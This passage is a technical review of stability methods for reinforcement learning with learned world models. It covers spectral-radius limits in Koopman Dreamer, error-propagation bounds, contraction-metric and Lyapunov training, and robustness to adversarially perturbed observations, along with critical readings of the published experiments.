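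The bound treats differences in z as an outside disturbance, but in an imagined rollout they partly come from differences in h. The policy also takes h as input, so two rollouts with different values of h generally have different actions. Through both z and the actions, part of the gap in h carries over to the next h, which can raise the growth factor. If the radius is 0.95 and the bilinear term, the path through z and the path through the policy add at most 0.03 each, the worst-case factor is 1.04. This is above 1, so the limit of e/(1 − k) no longer applies.

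Even for fixed actions, it is unclear whether k is below 1 in the trained models. With a radius of 0.95, this would require L to be below 0.05, and Li and colleagues did not measure L.

### Temporary growth despite small eigenvalues

Limiting the spectral radius of an ordinary matrix would not give the same bound, because gaps can still grow for a while, as in the matrix example in the first section. With a spectral radius of 0.9 instead of 0.8, the rows are (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), and the second variable keeps feeding the first while both decay. A gap of 1 in the second variable becomes a gap of

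5n · 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

in the first after n steps. This peaks at about 19 after nine or ten steps, is still about 17 after 15 steps, and falls below 1 only after 55. A rotation-and-scaling block with the same radius would have reduced the gap to 0.21 after 15 steps.

The block avoids the temporary growth because a rotation preserves length, so the block multiplies every gap by exactly r, whatever the gap's direction. No pair affects another. A matrix made of such blocks is normal, meaning that multiplying it by its transpose gives the same result in either order. For a normal matrix, the spectral radius equals the largest stretch in a single step, so a radius below 1 rules out even temporary growth.

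If the matrix changes from step to step, temporary growth can become permanent. Sornette, Saiprasad and Troude (2026), in *Non-Normal Route to Chaos*, demonstrated this using matrices with rows (0.7, 0.2c) and (0.2/c, 0.7), whose eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5 for every c. When c = 5, applying the matrix repeatedly eventually shrinks every gap, but alternating it with its transpose can make a gap grow indefinitely, by an average of 37 per cent per step.

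Sornette and colleagues built four systems that switch between such orientations and keep the state within a bounded region. All four became chaotic once c was large enough, although the spectral radius stayed below 1 at every point. The first system, whose matrix depends on where the state lies, became chaotic at a c of about 2.5. The off-diagonal entries are then only about 0.49 and 0.08, so chaos does not require an extreme matrix.

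In Koopman Dreamer, A is normal and the same at every step, so A alone cannot produce this mechanism. The bilinear term can, because G multiplies h by a matrix that depends on the action and is generally not normal, so the combined matrix changes with the action. The bound covers this case as long as k is below 1, because L measures the largest stretch rather than an eigenvalue. If k is above 1, a small spectral radius of A no longer guarantees anything about the rollout.

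Normality also restricts what A can represent. A puck on frictionless ice keeps its speed, and its position changes by that speed at every step, so its transition matrix has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). A small error in speed therefore causes an ever larger error in position. No linear change of coordinates turns this matrix into rotations and scalings. With a little friction, suitable coordinates exist, but their axes are almost parallel, so a gap in speed between two trajectories appears as two large components that nearly cancel. As one component fades, they cancel less, and the predicted positions move apart even though the gap in the latent state is shrinking. The decoder can thus reintroduce temporary growth that the bound rules out for h.

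A training penalty can encourage the same property without fixing the form of the update. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (Pervez and Locatello, 2026) uses two such penalties. The first grows with each Jacobian's distance from a normal matrix. The second grows with how much the product of two successive Jacobians depends on their order. If all the Jacobians are normal and their order makes no difference, gaps cannot grow faster than the spectral radii allow. Like GPLD, the method estimates its penalties with random probes, and it adds no computation after training.

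Pervez and Locatello tested the penalties on models of waves, fluids and weather. On a chaotic two-dimensional flow, the penalties cut the network's error after 200 steps to one ninth. On a wave equation, one type of network predicted a single step about four times more accurately without the penalties, but its rollouts became unstable after about 100 steps, while the penalised version stayed bounded for 2,000. They also fine-tuned FourCastNet, a large weather model, on three years of data it had already seen. Ordinary fine-tuning roughly tripled the error of its ten-day temperature forecast, whereas fine-tuning with the penalties reduced it by 41 per cent.

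The accompanying theorem is less informative than these results because it assumes that every Jacobian shrinks gaps in all directions, which rules out temporary growth. None of the experiments includes a policy.

### From prediction error to return

A smaller prediction error helps the agent only if it improves estimates of the return. In 2018, *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* connected the two. Its bound on the prediction error has the same form as the one for Koopman Dreamer, with the largest one-step error Δ in place of e and a Lipschitz constant K in place of k. K is the smaller of the model's and the environment's Lipschitz constants. The theorem also covers random environments. It measures error with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the real one.

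Because K is the smaller of the two constants, a smooth model can keep the error bound finite even in an environment that amplifies errors, but the bound is useless if the model's one-step error Δ is too large. If the model in the one-variable example uses 0.95 instead of 1.1, its one-step error is 0.15 times the size of x. For states between −1 and 1, Δ is 0.15 and the bound approaches 0.15/(1 − 0.95) = 3, although two states in this range can differ by at most 2.

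A second theorem bounds the error in the estimated discounted return by

γ · K_R · Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)),

where K_R is the Lipschitz constant of the reward. The sum behind this formula is finite only if γK is below 1. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900 times K_R·Δ for K = 1, about 1,660 times for K = 0.95 and about 620 times for K = 0.85.

For K = 1, the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls error that grows this way a major issue and presents the Lipschitz constraint as one way to reduce it. The survey also notes that the proof assumes a single possible action and a reward that depends only on the state. The bound can therefore describe one fixed closed loop, but it does not show how the policy's sensitivity contributes to the error.

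Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, extended the result to a policy and a learned reward model. For deterministic dynamics and a deterministic policy, the error in the return is at most

ε_r / (1 − γ) + γ · L_r · (1 + L_π) · ε_f / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ · L_f · (1 + L_π))).

Here ε_r and ε_f are the largest one-step errors of the reward model and the dynamics model, and L_f, L_r and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics, the reward and the policy. Lowering any of these constants tightens the bound if the one-step errors stay the same. Timor and colleagues point out that those errors may grow, because a representation that makes the dynamics smoother can also make the dynamics model less accurate.

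The bound requires γ·L_f·(1 + L_π) to be below 1, and many control problems violate this. In the one-variable system L_f is 1.1, so with γ = 0.99 the condition fails for every policy, even u = −0.3x, which makes all trajectories converge. The formula treats the policy's reaction and the environment's drift as if they always pushed in the same direction, so it does not account for feedback that corrects the drift. An object that stays where it is has an L_f of at least 1, so L_π would have to be below about 0.01.

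Timor and colleagues tested the inequality on 525 small artificial problems, and it held in all of them. In the median case, the bound was 29 times larger than the actual error on linear problems with a quadratic reward and 286 times larger on randomly generated ones. In the tightest cases, the two were almost equal. They did not test a Dreamer agent, so nobody knows how loose the bound would be for one.

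Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derived a similar bound for models of networks whose nodes are agents, tools or tasks. Their bound includes an extra factor for the temporary growth that non-normal matrices allow. They also found that a worst-case growth factor can be a poor predictor of divergence. On networks in which every node connects to every other, the estimated factor was about 225 per step, yet no rollout diverged in any of three seeds. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the factor was about 24, and rollouts diverged in all three seeds.

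### Returns on nine control tasks

Li and colleagues trained Koopman Dreamer for 500,000 environment steps on nine Control Suite tasks where the observations are quantities such as joint angles and speeds. The table compares its average returns with those published for Dreamer V3.

| Task | Dreamer V3 | Koopman Dreamer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 131.7 | 292.3 | +160.6 |
| Cartpole | 856.0 | 873.3 | +17.3 |
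| Cheetah | 596.3 | 692.8 | +96.5 |
| Hopper Stand | 650.4 | 859.1 | +208.7 |
| Reacher | 961.8 | 979.0 | +17.2 |
| Reacher Hard | 948.6 | 987.0 | +38.4 |
| Walker Stand | 957.2 | 982.4 | +25.2 |
| Walker Walk | 881.0 | 942.3 | +61.3 |
| Walker Run | 655.5 | 572.0 | −83.5 |

Koopman Dreamer did better on eight of the nine tasks, and its average return was 798, compared with 738. Acrobot and Hopper Stand account for about two thirds of the net gain. The model-free algorithm D4PG, whose scores also come from published results, beat both agents on Cartpole and Walker Walk.

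Li and colleagues did not rerun any of the baselines or state how many seeds they used for Koopman Dreamer. Both omissions matter because differences in settings and chance can move the baseline by more than most of the gains in the table. When Sonigra and Kumar ran Dreamer V3 themselves, its average return on Walker Run after a million steps was almost 200 points below the published figure for half a million. Their results also varied about ten times more between seeds on Hopper Stand than on Acrobot Swingup, so Koopman Dreamer's large gain on Acrobot is more convincing than its large gain on Hopper.

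Li and colleagues also tested the predictions by giving each world model 32 real observations and having it predict the next 64 steps from the recorded actions. Averaged over the 64 steps, Koopman Dreamer's squared error in the observations was 23 per cent lower than Dreamer V3's, with an improvement on eight tasks. At step 64, it was only 13 per cent lower. The error in h fell by 89 per cent, but this figure means little because each model learns its own latent coordinates, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Koopman Dreamer also predicted rewards better on average, but at the last step its mean error over the tasks was slightly higher than Dreamer V3's.

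Koopman Dreamer's additional losses train it on a task similar to this test. Dreamer V3 has no such losses, so Koopman Dreamer would probably have an advantage even if its radii had no limit.

### Drone navigation

In the second set of experiments, a simulated drone had to reach a target among 120 cylindrical obstacles, using a 280-dimensional laser scan of its surroundings. Li and colleagues trained the Dreamer V3 baseline themselves for these experiments. They tested one trained copy of each agent in 240 episodes, spread over four targets and three obstacle arrangements.

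Koopman Dreamer reached the target in 73.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 53.8 per cent for Dreamer V3 and 15.8 per cent for D4PG. Its episodes averaged 195 steps, compared with 360 for Dreamer V3. Its mean return was slightly lower than Dreamer V3's (162 against 169), but its median return was higher.

With 240 episodes each, a gap of 20 percentage points is almost certainly a real difference between these two trained agents. It is much weaker evidence of a difference between the two methods, because another training run of either could produce a much better or worse agent. Solving this problem would require more training seeds rather than more episodes.

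#### Different radii

Li and colleagues trained six versions of the drone's world model with different upper limits on the radius to test the trade-off between damping and memory.

| Upper limit | Largest radius after training |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.849 |
| 0.95 | 0.881 |
| 1.00 | 0.912 |
| 1.05 | 0.943 |
| 1.10 | 0.971 |
| 1.20 | 1.026 |

The most strongly damped version had the lowest error in h after 64 steps, but it did not have the lowest error in any quantity the drone can observe. A radius of 0.881 gave the best predictions of the full observation, the laser scan and the velocity, and 0.943 gave the best predictions of the reward and the position relative to the target. Strong damping can make latent trajectories numerically similar while discarding information the decoder needs.

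Errors grew quickly when the radius exceeded 1. The squared error in h rose about 44-fold, from 0.052 at a radius of 0.943 to 2.27 at 1.026. With equal one-step errors and L = 0, the bound would allow an increase of about 88-fold, so it gives roughly the right scale here. Li and colleagues measured only prediction errors in this comparison and do not report whether the policies trained with different radii flew better or worse.

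Training seems to have had little influence on the radii. In all six versions, the largest radius lies 61 to 66 per cent of the way from the lower limit of 0.75 to the upper limit. In the main version, the radii started at 0.87, which is 60 per cent of the way. If the others started at the same relative position, their radii hardly moved, and the result depended mainly on the range the designer chose. Users would then have to search for a good range on each task, and Li and colleagues do recommend tuning it.

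#### Removing parts of the model

Li and colleagues also removed one component at a time and tested each version in 80 episodes with a single arrangement of obstacles. The last column gives the median squared change between successive actions in successful episodes.

| Version | Success | Collisions | Mean return | Change in action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 71.2% | 15.0% | 163.8 | 0.97 |
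| No limit on radii | 72.5% | 16.2% | 130.3 | 4.00 |
| No teacher | 68.8% | 28.7% | 143.2 | 1.06 |
| No bilinear term | 8.8% | 56.2% | 15.6 | 0.52 |

Without the limit on the radii, the drone reached the target just as often. Its mean return was 20 per cent lower, but the 95 per cent intervals overlap (141 to 185 with the limit, 108 to 152 without). The clearest effect was that its actions became much more erratic. Smoother actions would put less strain on a real drone's motors.

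The version without the limit kept the additional rollout losses, the bilinear term and the rotation-and-scaling blocks. Its high success rate suggests that these components, rather than the limit, account for most of the advantage over Dreamer V3. Li and colleagues tested neither Koopman Dreamer without the rollout losses nor Dreamer V3 with them, so the experiments cannot show how much these losses contribute. The experiments also do not test the effect of normality, because even the version without the limit uses rotation-and-scaling blocks.

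The limit did improve long predictions. Without it, the squared error in the full observation after 64 steps rose from 0.0160 to 0.0228, above Dreamer V3's 0.0181, and the error in velocity roughly quadrupled. The version without the limit still succeeded so often that errors 64 steps ahead seem to matter little to a policy that trains on 15-step rollouts. The bilinear term mattered most for the task, and the limit does not control how much that term contributes to growth.

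Li and colleagues report no training times. The update is simple, but the added losses require long predictions during training, which Dreamer V3 does not need.

They also did not perturb the observations or measure the largest Lyapunov exponent of the closed loop. Damping in h could help with a faulty sensor reading, because A shrinks the trace that the reading leaves in h by at least 5 per cent per step at a radius of 0.95 or less. But the policy also sees z, which the faulty reading changes directly. By the time the trace has faded, the policy may already have steered the drone onto a different course, and limiting the latent dynamics does not correct that.

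## Contraction penalties for policies trained on learned dynamics

A contraction penalty applies to the closed loop that the dynamics model and the policy form together, whereas the limit in Koopman Dreamer applies to only one part of the world model. The penalty grows wherever two neighbouring states fail to move closer in one step, and training can lower it by changing how the policy responds to the state.

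### The condition and the loss

Let f be the dynamics model, which predicts the next state x′ from the state x and the action u, and let π be the policy. The closed loop is x′ = f(x, π(x)), and the chain rule gives its Jacobian:

J = ∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂u · ∂π/∂x

The term ∂f/∂x describes how a gap would change if the action stayed the same, and the product adds the effect of the policy's response. In the one-variable system from the first section, these terms are 1.1 and −k.

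The contraction metric, a symmetric matrix M(x), defines the distance. For a small gap δ between two states, its squared length is δᵀMδ, where ᵀ marks the transpose. M must be positive-definite, meaning that δᵀMδ is positive for every nonzero gap. If M is the identity matrix, this length is the ordinary Euclidean distance.

One step turns δ into Jδ. Every gap therefore shrinks to at most ρ times its length, with ρ below 1, if

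J(x)ᵀ · M(x′) · J(x) − ρ² · M(x) ⪯ 0

at every state. The symbol ⪯ 0 means that the matrix on the left has no positive eigenvalue. To turn this into a loss, one can compute its largest eigenvalue at each sampled state and penalise it if it is positive. States where gaps already shrink fast enough add nothing.

The matrix from the previous section, with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), can stretch a gap about fivefold in one step, measured in ordinary distance. With ρ = 0.95, its penalty is about 25.7. If the second variable is weighted 100 times more heavily, the rows in the new units are (0.9, 0.05) and (0, 0.9). A step then multiplies a gap by at most 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, so the penalty is zero. The corresponding M has 1 and 10,000 on its diagonal because it measures squared length.

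The new metric does not change the trajectories, and a gap in the second variable still grows about 19-fold before it decays. If the eigenvalues of M lie between m and m̄, contraction only guarantees that an ordinary gap after t steps is at most

√(m̄/m) · ρᵗ

times its initial size. Here this is 100 · 0.95ᵗ, which falls below 1 only after 90 steps. A designer who wants to prevent large temporary growth therefore has to limit m̄/m as well. With a ratio of at most 100, the guarantee would allow at most tenfold growth, so no such metric could certify this matrix.

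### Tracking with known dynamics

A suitable metric is hard to guess for a robot, so most of these methods train a neural network to output M(x) while they train the policy. *Learning Certified Control Using Contraction Metric* (Sun, Jha and Fan, 2020) did this for robots with known dynamics. A planner supplies a reference trajectory of states and actions for the robot to follow. The policy outputs exactly the reference action whenever the robot is on the reference, so the reference is itself a trajectory of the closed loop. If the closed loop contracts, all other trajectories converge to the reference.

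Sun and colleagues work in continuous time, where the condition becomes

dM/dt + M(A + BK) + (A + BK)ᵀM + 2λM ≺ 0.

A describes how the state's rate of change depends on the state, B how it depends on the action, and K how the action depends on the state. The symbol ≺ 0 means all eigenvalues are negative. Gaps measured with M then shrink at least as fast as e^(−λt).

C3M, the method developed by Sun and colleagues, never runs the robot during training. It draws 130,000 random combinations of state, reference state and reference action, and penalises violations of the contraction condition at each. With this penalty alone, only about 1 per cent of samples satisfied the condition. The share rose to almost 100 per cent when Sun and colleagues added losses for the metric alone, which concern the directions that the robot's actuators cannot influence directly.

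They compared C3M with PPO, with model predictive control (MPC), which replans at every step, and with an older method that searches for polynomial metrics. The main tests covered two drone models, a drone flying close to the ground, and a Segway. They reported the accumulated tracking error at the 95th percentile of the test runs. C3M had the lowest error on all four systems, between 0.59 and 0.77, while PPO's ranged from 0.74 to 1.42. On a simpler car model, PPO's error was slightly lower, at 0.275 against C3M's 0.290. C3M needed less than half a millisecond per action, and MPC needed 2 to 3.5 seconds.

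These comparisons tested recovery from a wrong starting state. Sun and colleagues also proved that if a continuing disturbance changes the state at a rate of at most ε, the tracking error eventually stays below √(m̄/m) · ε/λ. With the eigenvalue range and contraction rate they aimed for on most robots, the bound is 20ε.

### Training on recorded data

Rezazadeh, Kia and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Contraction Policies from Offline Data*, replaced the known equations with a neural network that they trained on recorded trajectories. Their loss needs no Jacobian. For each recorded state x, the algorithm:

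1. draws a nearby state x̃ at random;
2. predicts the next states, x′ and x̃′, with the learned model and the current policy;
3. computes ‖Θ(x′)(x̃′ − x′)‖ − ‖Θ(x)(x̃ − x)‖, the change in the weighted distance, where M = ΘᵀΘ.

Training adjusts Θ and the policy together to minimise the average of this difference over the data. Contraction makes trajectories converge, but not necessarily at the target, so another term penalises the distance from the target after a set number of steps.

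This loss is looser than the eigenvalue penalty. Because it is an average, strong contraction at some states can offset expansion at others. For example, changes of −0.5, −0.5 and +0.4 average −0.2, even though one of the three gaps grew. The loss also does not set a rate ρ, and doubling Θ doubles every difference without changing which gaps shrink.

Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with four state variables and a simulated drone with ten. The policies had to bring each robot to a target from 256 starting states. All methods performed similarly on the car. On the drone, the researchers varied the quality of the learned model. The table gives the root-mean-square tracking error, or "failed" where a method did not produce a controller that was stabilising enough.

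| Model's test error | With contraction loss | Without it | MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000057 | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.16 |
| 0.000082 | 2.03 | 2.53 | 2.97 |
| 0.000114 | 2.21 | 3.32 | 6.46 |
| 0.000158 | 2.89 | 5.39 | failed |
| 0.000264 | 3.57 | failed | failed |

With the best model, the differences are small compared with the reported spread (between 0.65 and 0.97). The advantage of the contraction loss grows as the model gets worse, but the policy trained without it also used a different tracking loss, which summed the error over many steps, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the contraction loss. The recorded trajectories came from a controller that knew the true dynamics, which may have made the data unusually informative.

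The experiments include only errors in the model, not pushes or sensor noise. In a separate example with a double pendulum, the policy reached the target in the learned model, but under the true dynamics it held the arms slightly away from the target. A constant model error had the same effect in the one-variable system.

### What a check on a learned model guarantees

A policy that satisfies the contraction condition at every sampled state may still violate it between the samples, or in the real system because of errors in the learned model.

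Checking the condition on a grid can also cover the states between the samples. Suppose the largest eigenvalue changes by at most L per unit of distance and the grid spacing is τ. The condition then holds everywhere if the eigenvalue is below −Lτ at every grid point. Sun and colleagues verified a car policy this way, with L = 616.8. Even if the eigenvalue were −1 at every point, the spacing would have to be below about 0.0016, so the heading alone would need almost 3,900 values. Each further variable multiplies the number of grid points. They also estimated part of L as the largest slope at 10,000 random points, which could miss a steeper slope elsewhere and so weakens the claim of a strict guarantee.

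For the gap between model and reality, the error in the model's derivatives matters as well as the error in its predictions. A model that is wrong by 0.001 · sin(1000x) never misses by more than 0.001, but its slope can be wrong by 1. Suppose the Jacobian of the learned closed loop is wrong by at most Δ. With a constant metric, the real system still contracts if

ρ + √(m̄/m) · Δ < 1.

In the one-variable system, a model with the coefficient 0.95 instead of the true 1.1 has Δ = 0.15. The policy with k = 0.3 passes the test because 0.65 + 0.15 = 0.8 < 1. The passive policy contracts in the model but fails the test because 0.95 + 0.15 = 1.1, and it is unstable in the real system.

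The requirement is much stricter for the matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). With ρ = 0.95 and √(m̄/m) = 100, Δ must stay below 0.0005. A strict limit is needed here because if the true lower-left entry were 0.0021 instead of 0, one eigenvalue would exceed 1 and gaps would grow forever.

Rezazadeh and colleagues derived a condition that covers both problems. It requires a known limit on how fast the model's error can change as the state and action change. They bound the error everywhere using this limit, the largest error on the data, and the greatest distance from any state and action to the nearest data point. Contraction at the data points must then be strong enough to compensate for the model's error and the distance between points. They suggest estimating the limit statistically from the data, but do not report whether the trained car or drone policies met the condition.

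Later methods check such conditions more rigorously or restrict where they have to hold. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021) computes tracking bounds only within a trusted region around the data and keeps planned trajectories inside it. In its experiments, ignoring either the bounds or the region led to infeasible plans or unsafe behaviour. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, converts the margin by which a metric satisfies the condition into a tolerance for errors in the model and its Jacobian. In one experiment, Preciado transferred a certificate from a fitted model to the true system, but bounded the model's error using the true equations, which a robot that has to learn its dynamics doesn't have.

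A weaker guarantee requires no model. Sun and colleagues propose running the finished policy repeatedly and recording the tracking error of each run. After 19 runs, a new run from the same distribution has at most a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the largest recorded error. This limits the error for similar starting states and references, but does not establish contraction.

### Using the metric in the reward

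Cho, Tsukamoto and Tran (2025), in *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness*, reduced the policy's dependence on the learned model. Their method, CARL, uses the model only to train the metric. PPO then trains the policy in a simulator with the reward

1 / (1 + (x − x*)ᵀ M (x − x*)),

where x* is the reference state. The reward is 1 on the reference and falls towards 0 as the weighted error grows. Unlike C3M's loss, it makes the policy account for errors later in the trajectory. *QuaDUE-CCM* (2022), a method for quadrotors, instead subtracts violations of the contraction condition from the reward.

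Cho and colleagues compared CARL with C3M and with PPO using the same reward but ordinary distance. They trained the dynamics model either on 100,000 samples spread over all states or on 10,000 samples close to reference trajectories. The table gives the accumulated tracking error, averaged over five seeds. PPO has only one column because it uses no dynamics model.

| Robot | CARL, broad data | C3M, broad data | CARL, narrow data | C3M, narrow data | PPO |
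|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.47 | 10.8 | 1.56 |
| Planar drone | 7.49 | 29.6 | 7.87 | 33.2 | 12.7 |
| Drone near the ground | 2.47 | 2.63 | 2.53 | 3.88 | 2.64 |
| Quadrotor | 5.55 | 6.97 | 5.75 | 5.96 | 5.84 |

On the car, narrow data increased C3M's error tenfold, a clear example of a contraction loss failing when the model's training data covers too few states. CARL's error rose by about a third, but its policy was trained on the simulator's true dynamics, while C3M used only the learned model. CARL therefore had more accurate dynamics as well as a different objective.

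The comparison with PPO is fairer and shows what the learned metric contributes. With broad data, CARL's error was 41 per cent lower than PPO's on the planar drone and 31 per cent lower on the car. The 95 per cent intervals overlap on the other two robots, and with narrow data they also overlap on the car.

Cho and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot, a flapping-wing drone and a six-legged robot. They ran every policy on each machine from five starting positions along one reference trajectory. CARL tracked best on all three. C3M failed on the wheeled robot and diverged in several runs on the six-legged one, and both C3M and PPO often drove the drone out of its safe area. These tests expose the policies to real friction, delays and modelling errors, but not to pushes of a known size. Training CARL for the six-legged robot took 18 per cent longer than training PPO and 8 per cent longer than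 training C3M.

For CARL, Cho and colleagues prove that if some contracting policy exists, a policy with the highest possible discounted return converges to the reference. PPO only approximates such a policy. Their guarantee of exponential convergence also requires the discount factor γ to be below e^(2λ̃Δt) − 1, where Δt is the time step and λ̃ is smaller than the contraction rate λ. With their target rate of 0.5 per second and ten actions per second, this limit is below 0.11. They trained with γ = 0.99, so the exponential guarantee does not apply at that rate.

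### Tasks with several good outcomes or contacts

Contraction suits tracking because the reference specifies one correct state for every moment, but many reinforcement learning tasks don't specify one. If a robot can pass a pillar on either side, two nearby starting states on opposite sides of the dividing line should lead to different routes, so the distance between the trajectories has to grow. A contraction penalty discourages this divergence and favours passing the pillar on the same side from every starting state. Similarly, Rezazadeh and colleagues note that a convex contracting region contains at most one equilibrium, so a contracting policy for Walker Stand could not allow several resting postures. This might reduce return only slightly, since one good posture is enough.

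Walking is harder to reconcile with strict contraction, which requires the gap between any two trajectories to shrink. A walker that starts ahead of another on flat ground normally stays ahead, and two walkers with the same gait can stay half a stride out of step indefinitely, though neither gap is a fault. A reference trajectory removes the problem by prescribing where the robot should be and which foot should be forward.

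Contacts conflict with the contraction condition even if there is only one good outcome. Suppose two balls, one slightly lower than the other, fall onto a floor at 1 metre per second and bounce back at half that speed. Just after the lower ball bounces, their velocities differ by 1.5 metres per second, however close together they started. Under any metric whose eigenvalues stay between fixed positive limits, the distance between their states therefore grows if they start close enough together.

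Sun and colleagues avoid this case by assuming smooth dynamics. *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) proposes a check that needs no Jacobian and can apply to non-smooth systems, but its verified example with a neural controller is a pendulum that makes no contact with other objects. The six-legged robot in Cho and colleagues' experiments makes contact with the ground, but its 23 state variables describe position, orientation and joint angles, not velocities, so the gaps that the metric measures do not include sudden changes in speed at impact.

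### Lyapunov functions

A related group of methods trains a Lyapunov function alongside the policy. This is a function V(x) that is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and falls along every trajectory. It works like a measure of remaining energy: if V keeps falling towards zero, the robot approaches the target. (Lyapunov exponents are named after the same mathematician but measure something else.)

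Contraction compares two trajectories with each other, while a Lyapunov function V compares one trajectory with a fixed target. Under a Lyapunov condition, two drones may pass a pillar on opposite sides and temporarily move apart, as long as V falls for both. The Lyapunov method needs an equilibrium, so it suits balancing a pole better than running, where the robot never comes to rest.

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020) alternates between a learner and a falsifier. The learner adjusts the policy and V to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. The falsifier then searches between those samples for states where the conditions fail and adds them to the training data. The method can also enlarge the region of attraction around the target, but its results still depend on the dynamics equations being right. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability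 Guarantees* (2022) extends the approach to learned dynamics, so it adds error bounds, which a solver checks.

Han and colleagues' Lyapunov-based actor-critic (2020) is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. As *Battery Model Calibration with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes it, the critic learns a Lyapunov function from recorded transitions. The policy loss includes a condition that this function must decrease, and a multiplier weights that condition against the policy's entropy.

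### Contraction in Dreamer-style agents

There appears to be no published contraction loss for a Dreamer-style agent, but this is based on a limited search of papers from 2025 onward. The Dreamer objective in *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) has no such term. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (2026) applies contraction to the sampling process that generates an action rather than to the closed loop.

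The size of the latent state is one obstacle. For the six-legged robot, a full metric is a 23-by-23 matrix with 276 independent entries. For the 2,048 entries of h in Sonigra and Kumar's model, a full metric would have about 2.1 million independent entries at every state. A diagonal metric and the paired states of Rezazadeh and colleagues would avoid most of this computation.

The discrete variables in z are harder to handle because the gap jumps when a sampled category changes, as it does at a contact. A contraction loss could use the probabilities instead of the samples, but it would measure contraction in a smoother system than the one the policy trains in.

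Contraction in the latent state would also be weak evidence that the robot's real states converge if the encoder discards information. Two real states that differ only in a discarded variable have the same latent state, so the latent distance between them is zero even while the real distance grows. *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* leaves latent models learned from images to future work.

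## Penalising the policy's response to altered observations

A contraction penalty needs a dynamics model, because it compares what follows from two neighbouring states. A simpler approach needs only the policy, and penalises it when a small change in its observation causes a large change in its action. Researchers developed much of this approach to defend agents against attackers who alter observations, so they tested it under attack. Young and Pugeault did not test their divergence penalty this way.

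### The worst alteration of an observation

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) assume that an attacker can replace the observation of a state s with any ŝ from a set B(s) of similar observations. The state itself stays the same, as when a car's satellite navigation is off by a few metres. For simulated robots, B(s) contains every observation whose entries each differ from the true ones by at most ε on a normalised scale.

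PPO draws each action from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance C. The method, state-adversarial PPO (SA-PPO), adds this penalty to the policy loss, multiplied by a weight κ:

½ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ · C⁻¹ · (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

Each term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action distributions for the true observation and for the worst altered one. In the one-variable system with the policy u = −kx, an alteration of at most 0.1 changes the mean action by at most 0.1k. If the action noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is k²/2 at every state, so doubling k quadruples the penalty.

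An ordinary gradient search for the worst ŝ never moves if it starts at ŝ = s, because the difference in action and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds random noise to the search. The other, convex relaxation, replaces the network's nonlinear functions with simpler bounds and computes a guaranteed upper limit on the change in action over the whole of B(s). This takes a constant factor longer than evaluating the policy.

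### From altered actions to lost return

A theorem in the same paper connects the change in action to the return. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the action distributions for any state and any permitted alteration of it. (The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions.) Even the best possible attack then lowers the expected discounted return by at most

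2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · r_max · D,

where r_max is the largest absolute reward.

For γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D is about 19,800 · r_max. If rewards lie between 0 and r_max, no policy's return can exceed 100 · r_max, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.005. For a single normally distributed action, this limits the shift in the mean to little more than 1 per cent of the standard deviation. The theorem motivates the penalty, but it gives no useful guarantee for a policy whose action distribution changes noticeably with its observations.

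Zhang and colleagues also show that randomness can protect an agent. In an example with three states, the attacker makes the agent mistake one state for another, and the policy that is best without an attack earns nothing. A policy that picks actions at random still collects some reward because it ignores the observation. The divergence penalty for Dreamer V3 favours less random policies, so it could remove this protection.

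### Returns with and without an attack

The main experiments used Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, three walking tasks from the Gym collection, where returns can far exceed the Control Suite's limit of 1,000. The five attacks ranged from random noise to searches for the alteration that changes the action most or leads to the action with the lowest estimated value. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes, and its SA-PPO results are for the version with the noisy search. "Strongest attack" means the lowest return under any of the attacks.

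| Task | ε | PPO, no attack | PPO, random noise | PPO, strongest attack | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

Ordinary PPO kept at least 92 per cent of its return under random noise but lost around 80 per cent to an attacker with the same limit ε. A test with Gaussian noise, like Young and Pugeault's, is therefore weak evidence of how well a policy resists attacks.

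The penalty did not lower the return on these tasks, and on Humanoid it raised the return by about a quarter even without an attack. Because PPO's results vary between runs, Zhang and colleagues trained at least 15 agents per method and task, and the median penalised agent also withstood the attacks better. Simply training PPO on attacked observations failed. With attacks on half of the training steps, the hopper had a return of only 174 even when it was not attacked.

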